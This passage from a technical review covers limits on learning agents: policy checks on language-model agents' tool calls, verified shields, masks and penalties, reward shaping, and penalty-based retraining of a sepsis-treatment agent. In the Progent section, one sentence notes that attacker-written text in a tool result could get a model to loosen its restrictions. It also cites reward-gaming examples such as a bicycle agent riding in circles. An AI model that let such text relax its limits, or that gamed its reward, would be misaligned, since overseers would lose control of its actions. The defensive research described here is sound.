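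These savings show that an agent can improve on a conventional controller while working under 83 constraints, but nobody ran the agent without the constraints, so their effect on the savings is unknown. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because equipment running close to its maximum capacity leaves the agent fewer choices.

Agents built on language models act through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software, for example to run a command or change a booking. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote an organisation's policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and had a program check every call before it took effect. They tested five models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on the τ²-bench benchmark. Without the check, agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbade; with it,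 they executed none, which follows from how the system works.

Task success did not change significantly when the system told the agent which rule it had broken and gave it a hint. Four of the five models completed more tasks with this feedback than with a refusal alone. The system can also search for a similar call that the policy allows and that still does what the user wanted, much as projection finds the nearest permitted dose.

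Such a check is only as good as its rules. Some coding agents enforce rules by matching patterns in the text of each call, and *ActPlane* (2026) reports a test of this method on 38 rules from 15 software projects. A coding agent translated the rules into patterns, and the researchers ran five traces of agent activity for each rule. The outcome was correct in 86 of the 190 traces (45.3%). A trace counted as correct if the agent recovered from a violation, or if it finished compliant work without being wrongly interrupted. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the agent did not recover, rather than because the patterns were faulty. Still, 18 of the rules concerned more than one event, and a pattern in a single call is a poor way to express a rule such as "run the tests before submitting the code".

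Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so some systems have a language model write them. In *Sapien* (2026), a model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, then writes a policy for that task before the agent starts. *Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a model can also revise the restrictions after seeing the result of a tool call. This helps when the agent turns out to need another tool partway through the task, but it is risky because a result may contain text that an attacker wrote to get the model to loosen the restrictions.

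Developers can also train an agent to respect its rules. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), researchers trained an agent to use no more access than its task required. Its rate of "safe success" (completing a task without exceeding its authority) was 34.12 percentage points higher than that of an untrained version given the same rules. The researchers acknowledge that such training cannot guarantee compliance the way a permission check can.

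### Sets verified from a model

An action can be safe now and still lead to a state where no safe action remains. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge. They adapted an earlier idea called a *shield* to reinforcement learning. A computer builds the shield from a list of safety rules and a rough model of the system, and the shield masks or replaces any action that could eventually break a rule.

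Engineers write the rules in *temporal logic*, a language for statements about the order and timing of events. In this language, G means "always" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues use it to describe a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Two of its rules are

G(level < 100)

G((closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

The first rule keeps the tank from overflowing. The second rule requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds, which reduces wear. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second.

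The shield keeps the valve closed whenever the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and three seconds of maximum inflow would raise the level from 93 litres to 99. A simpler rule that checked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 97 litres, because the level could reach 99 at most in that time. But over the next two seconds the level could reach 103. Closing the valve early would break the timing rule, so the controller would have no safe action left.

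To find such limits, the computer starts with all the states that satisfy the rules and repeatedly removes those that might lead to trouble:

W₀ = all states that satisfy the rules

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ that have at least one action after which every possible next state is also in Wₖ

It stops when the set no longer shrinks. If W is the final set, the permitted set in each state is

P(s) = the actions after which every possible next state is in W

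Every state in W has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to a state in W, so the controller always has a permitted action available. For the tank, the computer searched a model of 602 states and built the shield in less than a second.

The proof requires the shield to consider every possible next state, which is also why the shield excludes some harmless actions. If the valve opened at 94 litres and the flows were average, the level would be only 97 litres three seconds later. The shield still forbids opening the valve because it has to allow for maximum inflow and no outflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some system that fits the model could go on to break a rule after that action. If engineers learned that the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, the valve could safely open at 94 litres. A better model can therefore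 let the shield permit more safe actions, but the agent would still lose any reward that depends on truly unsafe ones.

If a faulty pipe let in 3 litres per second, more than the model allows for, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow despite the proof. In traffic, covering every possibility would leave a car with no safe action, because another driver might always run into it. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the requirement so that it excludes unavoidable violations caused by others.

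In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most of them learned faster. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. In a water tank task, both kinds of agent reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached it sooner. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before it ran out of oxygen, without changing the agent's performance.

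These tasks were unlikely to show a large loss in performance from restricting the agent, because breaking the rules usually lowered its score anyway. In the driving simulation, for example, a crash brought a penalty and a restart. The best unrestricted driver would avoid crashing too, so a ban on crashing would barely reduce its score.

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) build safety into the action space. Their agent flies a simulated quadcopter by choosing from a small library of controllers, each certified to keep the drone inside a safe region. Learning improved the drone's hovering, and the agent needed no shield.

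However, the proof defines the safe region with a function that depends on the controller, so different controllers can have different safe regions. When the agent switches controllers, the drone could be inside the old controller's region but outside the new one's. To guarantee safety for any sequence of choices, the proof would need a single region that every controller keeps the drone inside.

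### A sepsis shield that permitted only optimal doses

A worst-case proof of survival is impossible in sepsis, because some patients die whatever their doctors do. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) calculates how much treatment can change outcomes in ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark with 716 patient states and the usual 25 actions, estimated from the records of about 17,000 patients. COOL-MC uses a *model checker*, a program that computes exact probabilities for a given model. The probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst possible policy to 0.8751 under the best. Under any policy, the chance of reaching a state with low blood pressure is at least 52.74%, so a shield that forbade every action that might lead there would leave some patients with no permitted dose.

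The two survival figures also show the most that restricting doses can reduce survival. As long as a limit leaves at least one dose for each patient, survival in this model cannot fall below 0.633, so no limit can lower it by more than about 24 percentage points. This maximum applies only to the benchmark, which represents treatment between 2001 and 2012. Its creators say it should not guide medical practice.

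Gross then trained an agent with a shield. The agent first learned to copy the optimal policy that the model checker had found, then practised for 25,000 episodes. During practice, whenever the agent chose a dose that the model checker had not identified as optimal, the shield replaced it with an optimal one. The trained policy achieved a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible.

That result followed from the experiment's design, because the agent started from an optimal policy and only ever experienced optimal doses. We cannot infer from it whether a shield against hazardous doses would preserve survival. This shield excluded doses for being suboptimal, and a hazard rule could still flag a dose that is optimal in the model.

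Gross found that the policy relied mainly on the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, which was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose, and that it could fail for patients whose dosing history does not match their condition in the usual way.

The benchmark's design probably encourages this, because the network receives each of the 716 states as a fixed set of 47 numbers and can memorise the best dose for each state using whichever numbers best tell the states apart. A shield checks only the recommended dose, not how the policy chose it. The policy could therefore pass every check in the model and still recommend a bad dose for a real patient whose measurements differ from all 716 sets.

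### Predicting medical dead-ends

When no treatment is certain to be safe, designers can base the limit on the probability of harm. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die regardless of later treatment. They propose that the more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead-end or to immediate death, the less often a policy should choose it. If the risk is at least 80%, the policy may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time.

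To estimate the risk, they set the task reward aside and give −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The value of an action, Q_D(s, a), then equals minus the probability of death if doctors choose the best possible treatment from then on. The cap is

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

A treatment with a Q_D of −0.8 gets a cap of 0.2. A second network learns from a reward of +1 for survival, and the researchers can use it to confirm a suspected dead-end.

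This cap is gentler than a mask, but it can do harm because it ignores the alternatives. Suppose the best dose for a very sick patient carries a 60% risk of death and the other 24 doses each carry a 90% risk. If doctors always gave the best dose, 40% of such patients would survive. The cap lets the policy choose that dose only 40% of the time, so survival falls to

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 22%

If every dose had a risk above 96%, the 25 caps would add up to less than 1 and no policy could satisfy them all. A rule that compared each dose with the safest one available would avoid both problems.

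Fatemi and colleagues used the estimates to flag dangerous treatments and states in the records of 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died. They did not test a capped policy on these data. The thresholds for a red flag were a 25% estimated risk of death and a 75% estimated chance of survival. Among patients in the test group who died, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Red flags lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of the patients who died, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

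The networks can evidently recognise many patients who are likely to die, but it is harder to show that other doses would have saved them. Fatemi and colleagues point out that survivors and non-survivors had similar risk estimates and severity scores before their first flag, and that the networks rated other available treatments as safer than the ones doctors gave. But the patients may have differed in ways that the records don't include.

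Another difficulty is that the researchers took the last entry in each deceased patient's records as the point of death. That entry sometimes came when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment, so the networks may have learned partly from doctors' judgement that a patient could not be saved.

Errors in this kind of learning also tend to make values too high, which here means the estimated risk is too low. This reduces false alarms but makes the method miss some dangerous treatments. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the networks on data from another hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments the networks flagged.

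### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Experts often follow rules that they could not write down. In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, a program tries to infer those rules from demonstrations. If an expert takes a long route when the reward favours a shortcut, the program infers that the shortcut breaks some rule. Many different rules can explain the same route, though. The agent may be unable to do its task if the program forbids everything the expert avoided, but it will break the real rules if the program forbids too little.

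Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) propose SafeQIL in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. The method estimates how likely each state is to belong to the expert's demonstrations, without producing an explicit list of rules. In unfamiliar states, it discourages the agent from valuing an action more highly than the action in a matching demonstration, so the agent is less likely to prefer an untried shortcut to what the expert did.

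The experiments compared SafeQIL with other methods on four simulated robot tasks, using 40 human demonstrations for each task and three training runs for each method. The agents could see the reward but not the *violation cost*, a score that rises when the robot breaks a safety rule. The table shows average results for one task, PointCircle2, in which the robot must stay within boundaries.

| | Reward | Share of unrestricted reward | Violation cost |
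|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted agent (SAC) | 58.8 | 100% | 392.2 |
| ICRL | 8.2 | 14% | 34.1 |
| SAC-GAIL | 11.9 | 20% | 34.0 |
| SafeQIL | 27.1 | 46% | 29.3 |
| VICRL | 26.3 | 45% | 5.5 |
| Human demonstrator | 24.3 | 41% | 0 |

ICRL learns an explicit constraint, and SAC-GAIL rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrator. Both reduced the violation cost by 91%, but ICRL kept only 14% of the reward and SAC-GAIL only 20%. SafeQIL kept more than twice as much reward with a slightly lower violation cost. VICRL, which estimates a range of possible constraints, earned about the same reward as SafeQIL with far fewer violations.

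The unrestricted agent's reward is a misleading baseline. The human demonstrator broke no rules and earned only 41% of it, so the unrestricted agent probably earned much of its reward by crossing the boundaries. To calculate how much reward an agent loses by being restricted, we would need to know how much the best safe policy could earn, which nobody has established. ICRL and SAC-GAIL earned much less than the human, which suggests that they also learned the task badly. Their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 17.1 and 9.6, so the exact percentages are unreliable. With different settings, ICRL earned 28.4, but its violation cost rose to 177.9.

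None of the methods did well on every task. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, VICRL and the best configuration of ICRL had violation costs of about 63, compared with 49 for the unrestricted SAC agent. The inferred constraints probably made almost no difference, because PPO, the algorithm underlying these methods, had violation costs of 57 and 61 in two configurations without constraints. SafeQIL reduced the violation cost to 34 on this task but kept only 19% of SAC's reward.

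In CarPush2, where a simulated car has to push an object, the human demonstrator earned a reward of 7.5 without breaking a rule. The unrestricted agent earned 1.5 with a violation cost of 245, and every method that learned from the demonstrations earned less than 1.5. The safety rules cannot explain these low rewards, since the human did much better while obeying them.

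## Penalising hazardous actions through the reward

A mask removes a flagged action for everyone. In the invented dosing example, patients who needed the maximum dose lost it along with those who didn't. A penalty leaves the dose available but makes the agent pay for it, and Festor and colleagues used this kind of limit when they retrained the AI Clinician. If λ is the size of the penalty, the agent learns from the reward

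r_λ(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · h(s, a)

where h is the hazard rule. The agent will still choose a flagged action if it is worth enough. To remove flagged action a from the best policy, the penalty must satisfy

λ > Q(s, a) − max Q(s, b), with the maximum taken over unflagged actions b

The right side is the advantage of the flagged action over the best unflagged one, and it sets the threshold for that state. If more decisions follow, both Q values must include any later penalties.

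The example has only one decision per patient. The threshold is 82 − 80 = 2 for patients without the special indication and 80 − 40 = 40 for patients with it.

| Penalty | Who gets the maximum dose | Hazard rate | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Everyone | 100% | 81.8 |
| Between 2 and 40 | Patients with the special indication | 10% | 80 |
| Above 40 | Nobody | 0% | 76 |

A penalty of 30 stops the needless doses and keeps the indicated ones. The agent's score after penalties is 80 − 0.1 × 30 = 77, which overstates the loss in performance because task value has fallen by only 1.8 points, from 81.8 to 80.

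A hazard rule with an exemption for the special indication would give the same result, but here the agent learned the exemption from the survival rates, so nobody had to write it. The agent can do this only if the state shows who has the indication. If the records omit it, the agent cannot distinguish these patients from the others, and across all patients the maximum dose is worth 81.8 and withholding it is worth 76. The threshold is then 5.8 for everybody, and a penalty of 30 stops every maximum dose. Lowering the penalty below 5.8 would not help, because everybody would then get the dose.

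The rewards for survival and death differ by 200 points, so a penalty of 30 is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the probability of survival. The designer's choice of λ determines how much a flagged dose must improve a patient's chance of survival for the agent to recommend it.

### How large a penalty has to be

Penalties add up when treatment takes many decisions. Suppose a patient will survive if the agent gives the maximum dose at all 18 decisions and will otherwise die. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 penalties of 30 total about 497 points at the start of treatment, while survival is worth only about 169 points more than death, so the agent would let the patient die. Any penalty above about 10 would have the same result, although a penalty of 30 preserved the indicated doses when there was only one decision.

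At the other extreme, a large enough penalty has the same effect on the best policy as a mask. The AI Clinician's rewards for survival and death lie between −100 and +100, so a penalty above 200 outweighs anything a flagged dose could gain, provided that every state has an unflagged dose. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) shows that, for a single decision, a designer can calculate a sufficient penalty if the values at stake are bounded, but no fixed penalty is always sufficient if they are unbounded. *VAM* (2026) describes a finite penalty as a soft limit that becomes a hard mask as the penalty grows towards infinity, but when rewards are bounded, a finite penalty is enough to produce the same best policy as a mask.

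Many designers penalise dangerous states instead of dangerous actions. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, for deterministic systems, any large enough finite penalty on failure makes the best policy safe wherever safety is possible, and that this policy earns as much as any safe policy can. Because a very large penalty can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems, they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, but designers usually can't calculate it.

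A penalty on states has to be larger when the harm comes long after the action that caused it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that receives −C at every step after a failure. An unsafe action might earn the maximum reward, r_max, for H steps before the failure, while a safe agent earns at least r_min at every step forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe action is certain to be worth more if

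C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 if failure comes after 10 steps, 1.7 after 100 steps and 151 after 500. A hazard rule avoids this growth because the agent receives the penalty as soon as it takes a flagged action.

The required penalty also depends on how much control the agent has. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can reach an unsafe state in one move or its goal in two. The agent loses one point per move, and both states end the episode. Without an extra penalty, it prefers the unsafe state because it loses one point instead of two. It will take the longer route only if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2. If its moves sometimes fail, it may get stuck on the way to the goal, and the penalty has to be larger still, or the agent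 will enter the unsafe state to stop losing points.

For problems of this kind, the researchers propose setting the reward for entering an unsafe state just below

(R_min − R_max) · D / C

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and D is the longest expected length of an episode from any state. C now measures control, which is how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example with reliable moves, the formula gives (−1 − 0) × 2 / 1 = −2. The researchers present this value as the exact threshold, but smaller penalties sometimes worked in their own example, so it is better to treat it as a cautious estimate.

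The formula requires facts that an agent rarely has, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues also developed a version that estimates the penalty during training. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Agents trained the standard way, or with either of two algorithms that cap expected hazard, earned high returns but often crashed. The agent with the learned penalty crashed far less and earned less. The researchers argue that it could still complete the task and earned less because the reward favours moving directly towards the goal. That explanation is plausible, but the penalty still reduced performance on the designers' own measure.

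### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Programmers also add rewards to help an agent learn faster. This practice, known as *reward shaping*, can easily change what the agent ends up doing. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward each time it turned towards the goal.

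Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ(s), and adds to the reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Their theorem is that every policy that is optimal with this *potential-based shaping* is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The proof is short. Starting in state s₀, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

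(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every later state. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is bounded and any final state has a potential of zero. The agent can't change this amount, because it depends only on where the agent starts. In terms of Q,

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

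Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action does not change. For example, an agent that rides a bicycle in a circle returns to its original potential and gains no net shaping reward.

Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of shaping offers this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the problem. Potential-based shaping can still change how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its initial Q estimates.

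The theorem implies that if the best policy includes a hazardous action, shaping that provably keeps the best policy also keeps that action. In the invented example, the best unrestricted policy gives everybody the maximum dose, and no choice of potentials will change that.

If a designer assigned a potential of −30 to states with dangerously high blood pressure and 0 to all others, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would lose 29.7 points when a patient entered such a state. After discounting, it would get exactly that amount back by the time the patient left, so the potential would give it no lasting reason to avoid high blood pressure. A penalty that reliably prevents hazardous actions has to change the problem the agent is solving. If a hazardous action is strictly the best one for the task, removing it lowers the best achievable task value.

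### How penalties go wrong

An agent may avoid a penalty without avoiding the hazard. With the 95 mmHg threshold, the sepsis rule flags neither the fourth vasopressor level at a pressure of 100 mmHg nor the highest level at 94 mmHg. If the estimated benefit of the drug changes gradually with the dose, the best unflagged action will often be very similar to the flagged one. Krasowski and colleagues describe the broader problem as a hackable reward, where the designer overlooks a detail and the agent learns unsafe behaviour that the reward doesn't punish. A mask based on the same rule would also allow the unflagged actions.

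Penalties can also make an agent avoid whole regions of states. In the earlier example of masked Q-learning, the first dose leads to a state with a flagged action worth 80 and an unflagged one worth 40, and the second leads to a state with an unflagged action worth 60. A penalty of 30 is below the threshold of 40 in the first state, so an agent already there would still take the flagged action. But the first dose is now worth only 80 − 30 = 50, so the agent chooses the second and loses 20 points of task value. A designer who checked only whether flagged actions remained available would miss this loss.

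Cars offer similar examples. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and judged that 13 rewarded or penalized particular driving habits instead of only measuring outcomes. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

Knox and colleagues also propose checking the size of a penalty by finding how often a car would have to crash for driving to be no better than staying put. If a car earned one point per kilometre and lost 100 points per collision, it would gain by driving even if it crashed every 150 kilometres. Most of the reward functions they examined failed such checks on risk. Some penalties were too small, while others were so large that the car would do best by not driving.

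Designers often tune penalties by trial and error until the agent behaves well. Knox and colleagues warn that this can have consequences nobody examines, partly because the reward comes to depend on the algorithm the designer used. Some methods instead adjust the penalty automatically to keep the expected hazard below a cap, but someone still has to choose the cap.

A penalty can also fail because of errors in the agent's estimates. Suppose the records for each state contain ten patients who received the maximum dose and ten who did not, with the survival rates of the invented example. The agent estimates Q from these outcomes, and the penalty is 30. In about 13% of the states without the special indication, the dose will by chance appear more than 30 points better, and the agent will keep giving it. In about 39% of the states with the indication, the dose will appear less than 30 points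 better, and the agent will withhold it from patients who need it. A mask is less selective, but it blocks every flagged dose regardless of errors in Q.

An agent that learns by trial and error also has to take flagged actions before it can learn from the penalty. Krasowski and colleagues note that such agents can be unsafe during training, especially at the start, and are not guaranteed to be safe afterwards. The agents may meet unfamiliar states or learn to act safely while ignoring the task. The AI Clinician learned from existing records, so its training put no patients at risk, but a penalty cannot guarantee that its recommendations will be safe.

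### Experiments with penalties and masks

Most direct comparisons of penalties and masks concern invalid actions. In an early 2020 comparison, Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game. An agent had to select a unit by its position on the map, and usually only two positions were valid, so a random choice was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.3% on the largest.

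The researchers compared a mask with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action, using four training runs per setting. The mask covered the choice of unit and attack target but not every possible mistake. The table gives the average return at the end of training. A return of 40 meant the agent had roughly solved the task.

| Map size | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask |
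|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40.00 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 40.00 |

The smallest penalty worked as well as the mask on the smallest map, but none of the penalties worked on the larger maps. On the largest map, agents trained without a penalty chose an invalid position about 198 times in a game of 200 steps. A penalty of 0.1 reduced this to zero, but those agents gathered almost nothing, so counting only invalid choices would have made them look completely successful.

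The masked agents found their first reward much sooner, after 0.07% of training on the largest map compared with 1.4% to 1.9% for the others. But they came to depend on the mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the average return on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17, and the agents chose an invalid position about 150 times per game. That return was still far higher than any penalized agent achieved there.

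*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one way training without a mask can fail. For example, an agent may have to walk down a long corridor to reach a staircase. "Descend" is useless everywhere except on the staircase, so each training step in the corridor makes the agent less likely to choose it. The agent's neural network uses many of the same parameters for all states and represents the staircase partly like the corridor, so "descend" also becomes less likely on the staircase before the agent has ever reached it. The researchers call this *valid action suppression*.

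They prove for a simplified network that starts with n equally likely actions that, after T training steps, the probability of the action in the unvisited state s* is at most

π_T(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

K_T is the sum of the downward pushes from all the training steps so far. A push is stronger the more similarly the network represents the visited states and s*, and the more negative the action's advantage is in the visited states. Because K_T is in the exponent, the action's probability in s* can fall very quickly. Rewarding the agent for keeping its choices varied keeps this probability above a minimum but makes learning less efficient.

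Zabounidis and colleagues observed this effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The probability that an agent on a staircase would descend started at about 0.023 and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In masked agents, it was between about 0.5 and 1.

The effect on final performance was much smaller. With three network designs, masked agents earned returns of 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6, compared with 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9 for unmasked agents. On a simpler version of the game, the two performed about equally. The mask mainly saved training time. With the largest network, masked agents needed 63% of their training to reach a return of 1.0 and unmasked agents needed 84%, although these figures varied by 11 or 12 percentage points between runs.

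Invalid actions in Craftax do nothing, so these results show the effect of having no mask, not of a penalty. In the researchers' other test environment, the default penalty for an invalid action was 0.01 points. Their formula suggests that a larger penalty would make suppression worse, because it makes the invalid action's advantage more negative.

The same could happen with drug doses. Suppose a neural network trains mostly on patients with high blood pressure and receives a penalty whenever it gives them the maximum vasopressor dose. The network may also become less likely to give that dose to patients with dangerously low pressure, who may need it. The original AI Clinician avoids this because it stores a separate value for each state, so a penalty in one state doesn't directly change its estimates for similar ones.

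### Invalid actions and hazardous actions

Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, call penalties for invalid actions "fundamentally flawed" as a way to learn which actions are allowed. One attempt is enough to establish whether an action is valid, but an agent usually has to try an action many times to estimate its value because rewards are noisy. A penalty mixes the certain fact of validity into the noisy reward, so the agent may keep repeating a mistake it could have ruled out immediately. The paper studies problems where the designer can't calculate in advance which actions are valid, such as building designs that each need a long simulation. Its algorithms record the result of every attempt and use it to rule out related actions.

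This argument is convincing for invalid actions but less so for a written hazard rule. The designer already knows which doses the rule flags, so the agent doesn't need to learn this through training. The reason to use a penalty is that some flagged doses may be worth giving.

Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as invalid if it is impossible or unsafe, such as walking into lava. Their theorem assumes that every invalid action is worth less than some valid one. That is reasonable for lava, which kills the player, but in the invented example, giving the flagged dose is worth more than withholding the drug for every patient. Training would make the agent more likely to choose the dose, and would begin to suppress that choice only if the penalty exceeded the dose's advantage.

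An invalid action is never the best choice, so the size of its penalty affects only how well the agent learns, not which policy is best. For a hazardous action, the size of the penalty determines which patients still receive it. The main disadvantage of masking a hazardous dose is that it can reduce task value. The experiments with games could not have revealed this, because masking an invalid action does not.

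A designer can combine the two methods by masking the doses that no patient should receive and penalising those that only a few patients need. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* notes that the adaption penalty also changes the agent's objective. An agent can avoid that penalty without losing task value by proposing the permitted action itself, but it has no such substitute for the maximum dose when a patient has the special indication.

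## Retraining a sepsis-treatment agent with penalties for hazardous doses

The 30-point penalty in the invented example is the one Festor and colleagues chose for the AI Clinician. A real agent estimates survival from hospital records and makes a series of decisions for each patient, so the researchers could not calculate the penalty's effect in advance. They had to retrain the agent and count its flagged choices, which fell slightly in number. Their evidence that the penalty did not reduce survival is much weaker.

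### The original AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained the system on data from MIMIC-III, a public database of 61,532 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They selected 17,083 intensive-care admissions with sepsis. In 18.9% of these, the patient died within 90 days. They trained the model on 80% of the selected admissions and used the rest to choose between versions of it. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States, where the only deaths recorded were those in hospital.

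The developers used k-means clustering to form the 750 patient states. More clusters would have described patients more precisely, but with over 1,000, many would have held very few records. The clusters also depend on which records the algorithm receives, so the developers built 500 models from different random selections of records. They kept the model whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

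For each drug, the four levels above "none" each covered a quarter of the non-zero doses that clinicians had given. Recommending a level meant recommending the median dose within it.

The agent's developers had already limited its choices by excluding transitions seen fewer than five times, which left only doses that clinicians had used fairly often. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states.

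On the test hospitals, the developers estimated the value of the agent's policy at 84.5 and the clinicians' policy at 56.9. The agent recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave. It recommended a vasopressor 30% of the time, while the clinicians gave one 17% of the time.

### AMLAS and the four scenarios

The 2018 study estimated how well the agent would do on average but gave little information about whether particular recommendations were dangerous. Festor and colleagues examined this using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Engineers who use AMLAS start from the harm that the whole system could do, derive requirements for the learned component, and then test and revise the component until it meets them. According to NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, the method covers six stages of a component's life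 and includes patterns of argument for a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Festor and colleagues left out data management and testing in the field.

AMLAS does not contain a list of hazards for sepsis, so the team had to write one. According to University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post by two of the researchers, the safety engineer Yan Jia noticed that the AI Clinician had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions. The clinicians on the team then described situations in which a patient gets far too little or far too much of either drug, and revised the descriptions several times. The project's web page, University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, mentions five scenarios, but the published study has four.

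The table gives their definitions, with pressures in mmHg, and the number of decisions in the records that met each condition.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Flagged treatment | Decisions in this condition | Flagged decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
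| C | Arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Doctors have used it to judge whether a patient needs fluid. Festor and colleagues call it a poor guide and chose it only because the records contained no closer measure.

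The four counts in the last column add up to 22,489, but the study gives a total of 21,489. The difference may arise because one decision can meet two conditions, though a gap of exactly 1,000 could also be an error. With either total, untreated low blood pressure (scenario A) makes up about 70% of the clinicians' flagged decisions, so the total is a poor measure of the other hazards. If an agent eliminated every maximum vasopressor dose at high blood pressure and changed nothing else, the total would fall by at most 14%.

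### The penalty and its effect on flagged choices

Festor and colleagues kept the original reward for survival but subtracted 30 points for every recorded decision that matched a hazardous scenario. They then retrained the agent on the records using Q-learning. They found the 30-point penalty by trial and error and describe it as "necessary and sufficient to alter the AI policy", which is a much lower standard than removing the flagged actions.

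They compared the clinicians' decisions with both agents' recommendations at the same 984,269 points in the training data.

| | Flagged choices | Hazard rate | Estimated value, median (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 (−1.5 to 0.6) |
| Original agent | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 (99.5 to 99.5) |
| Retrained agent | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 (89.2 to 90) |

The retrained agent made 12% fewer flagged choices than the clinicians, but the original agent had already achieved more than half of that reduction. Retraining removed a further 1,150 flagged choices, about 6% of the original agent's total, or one for every 860 decisions.

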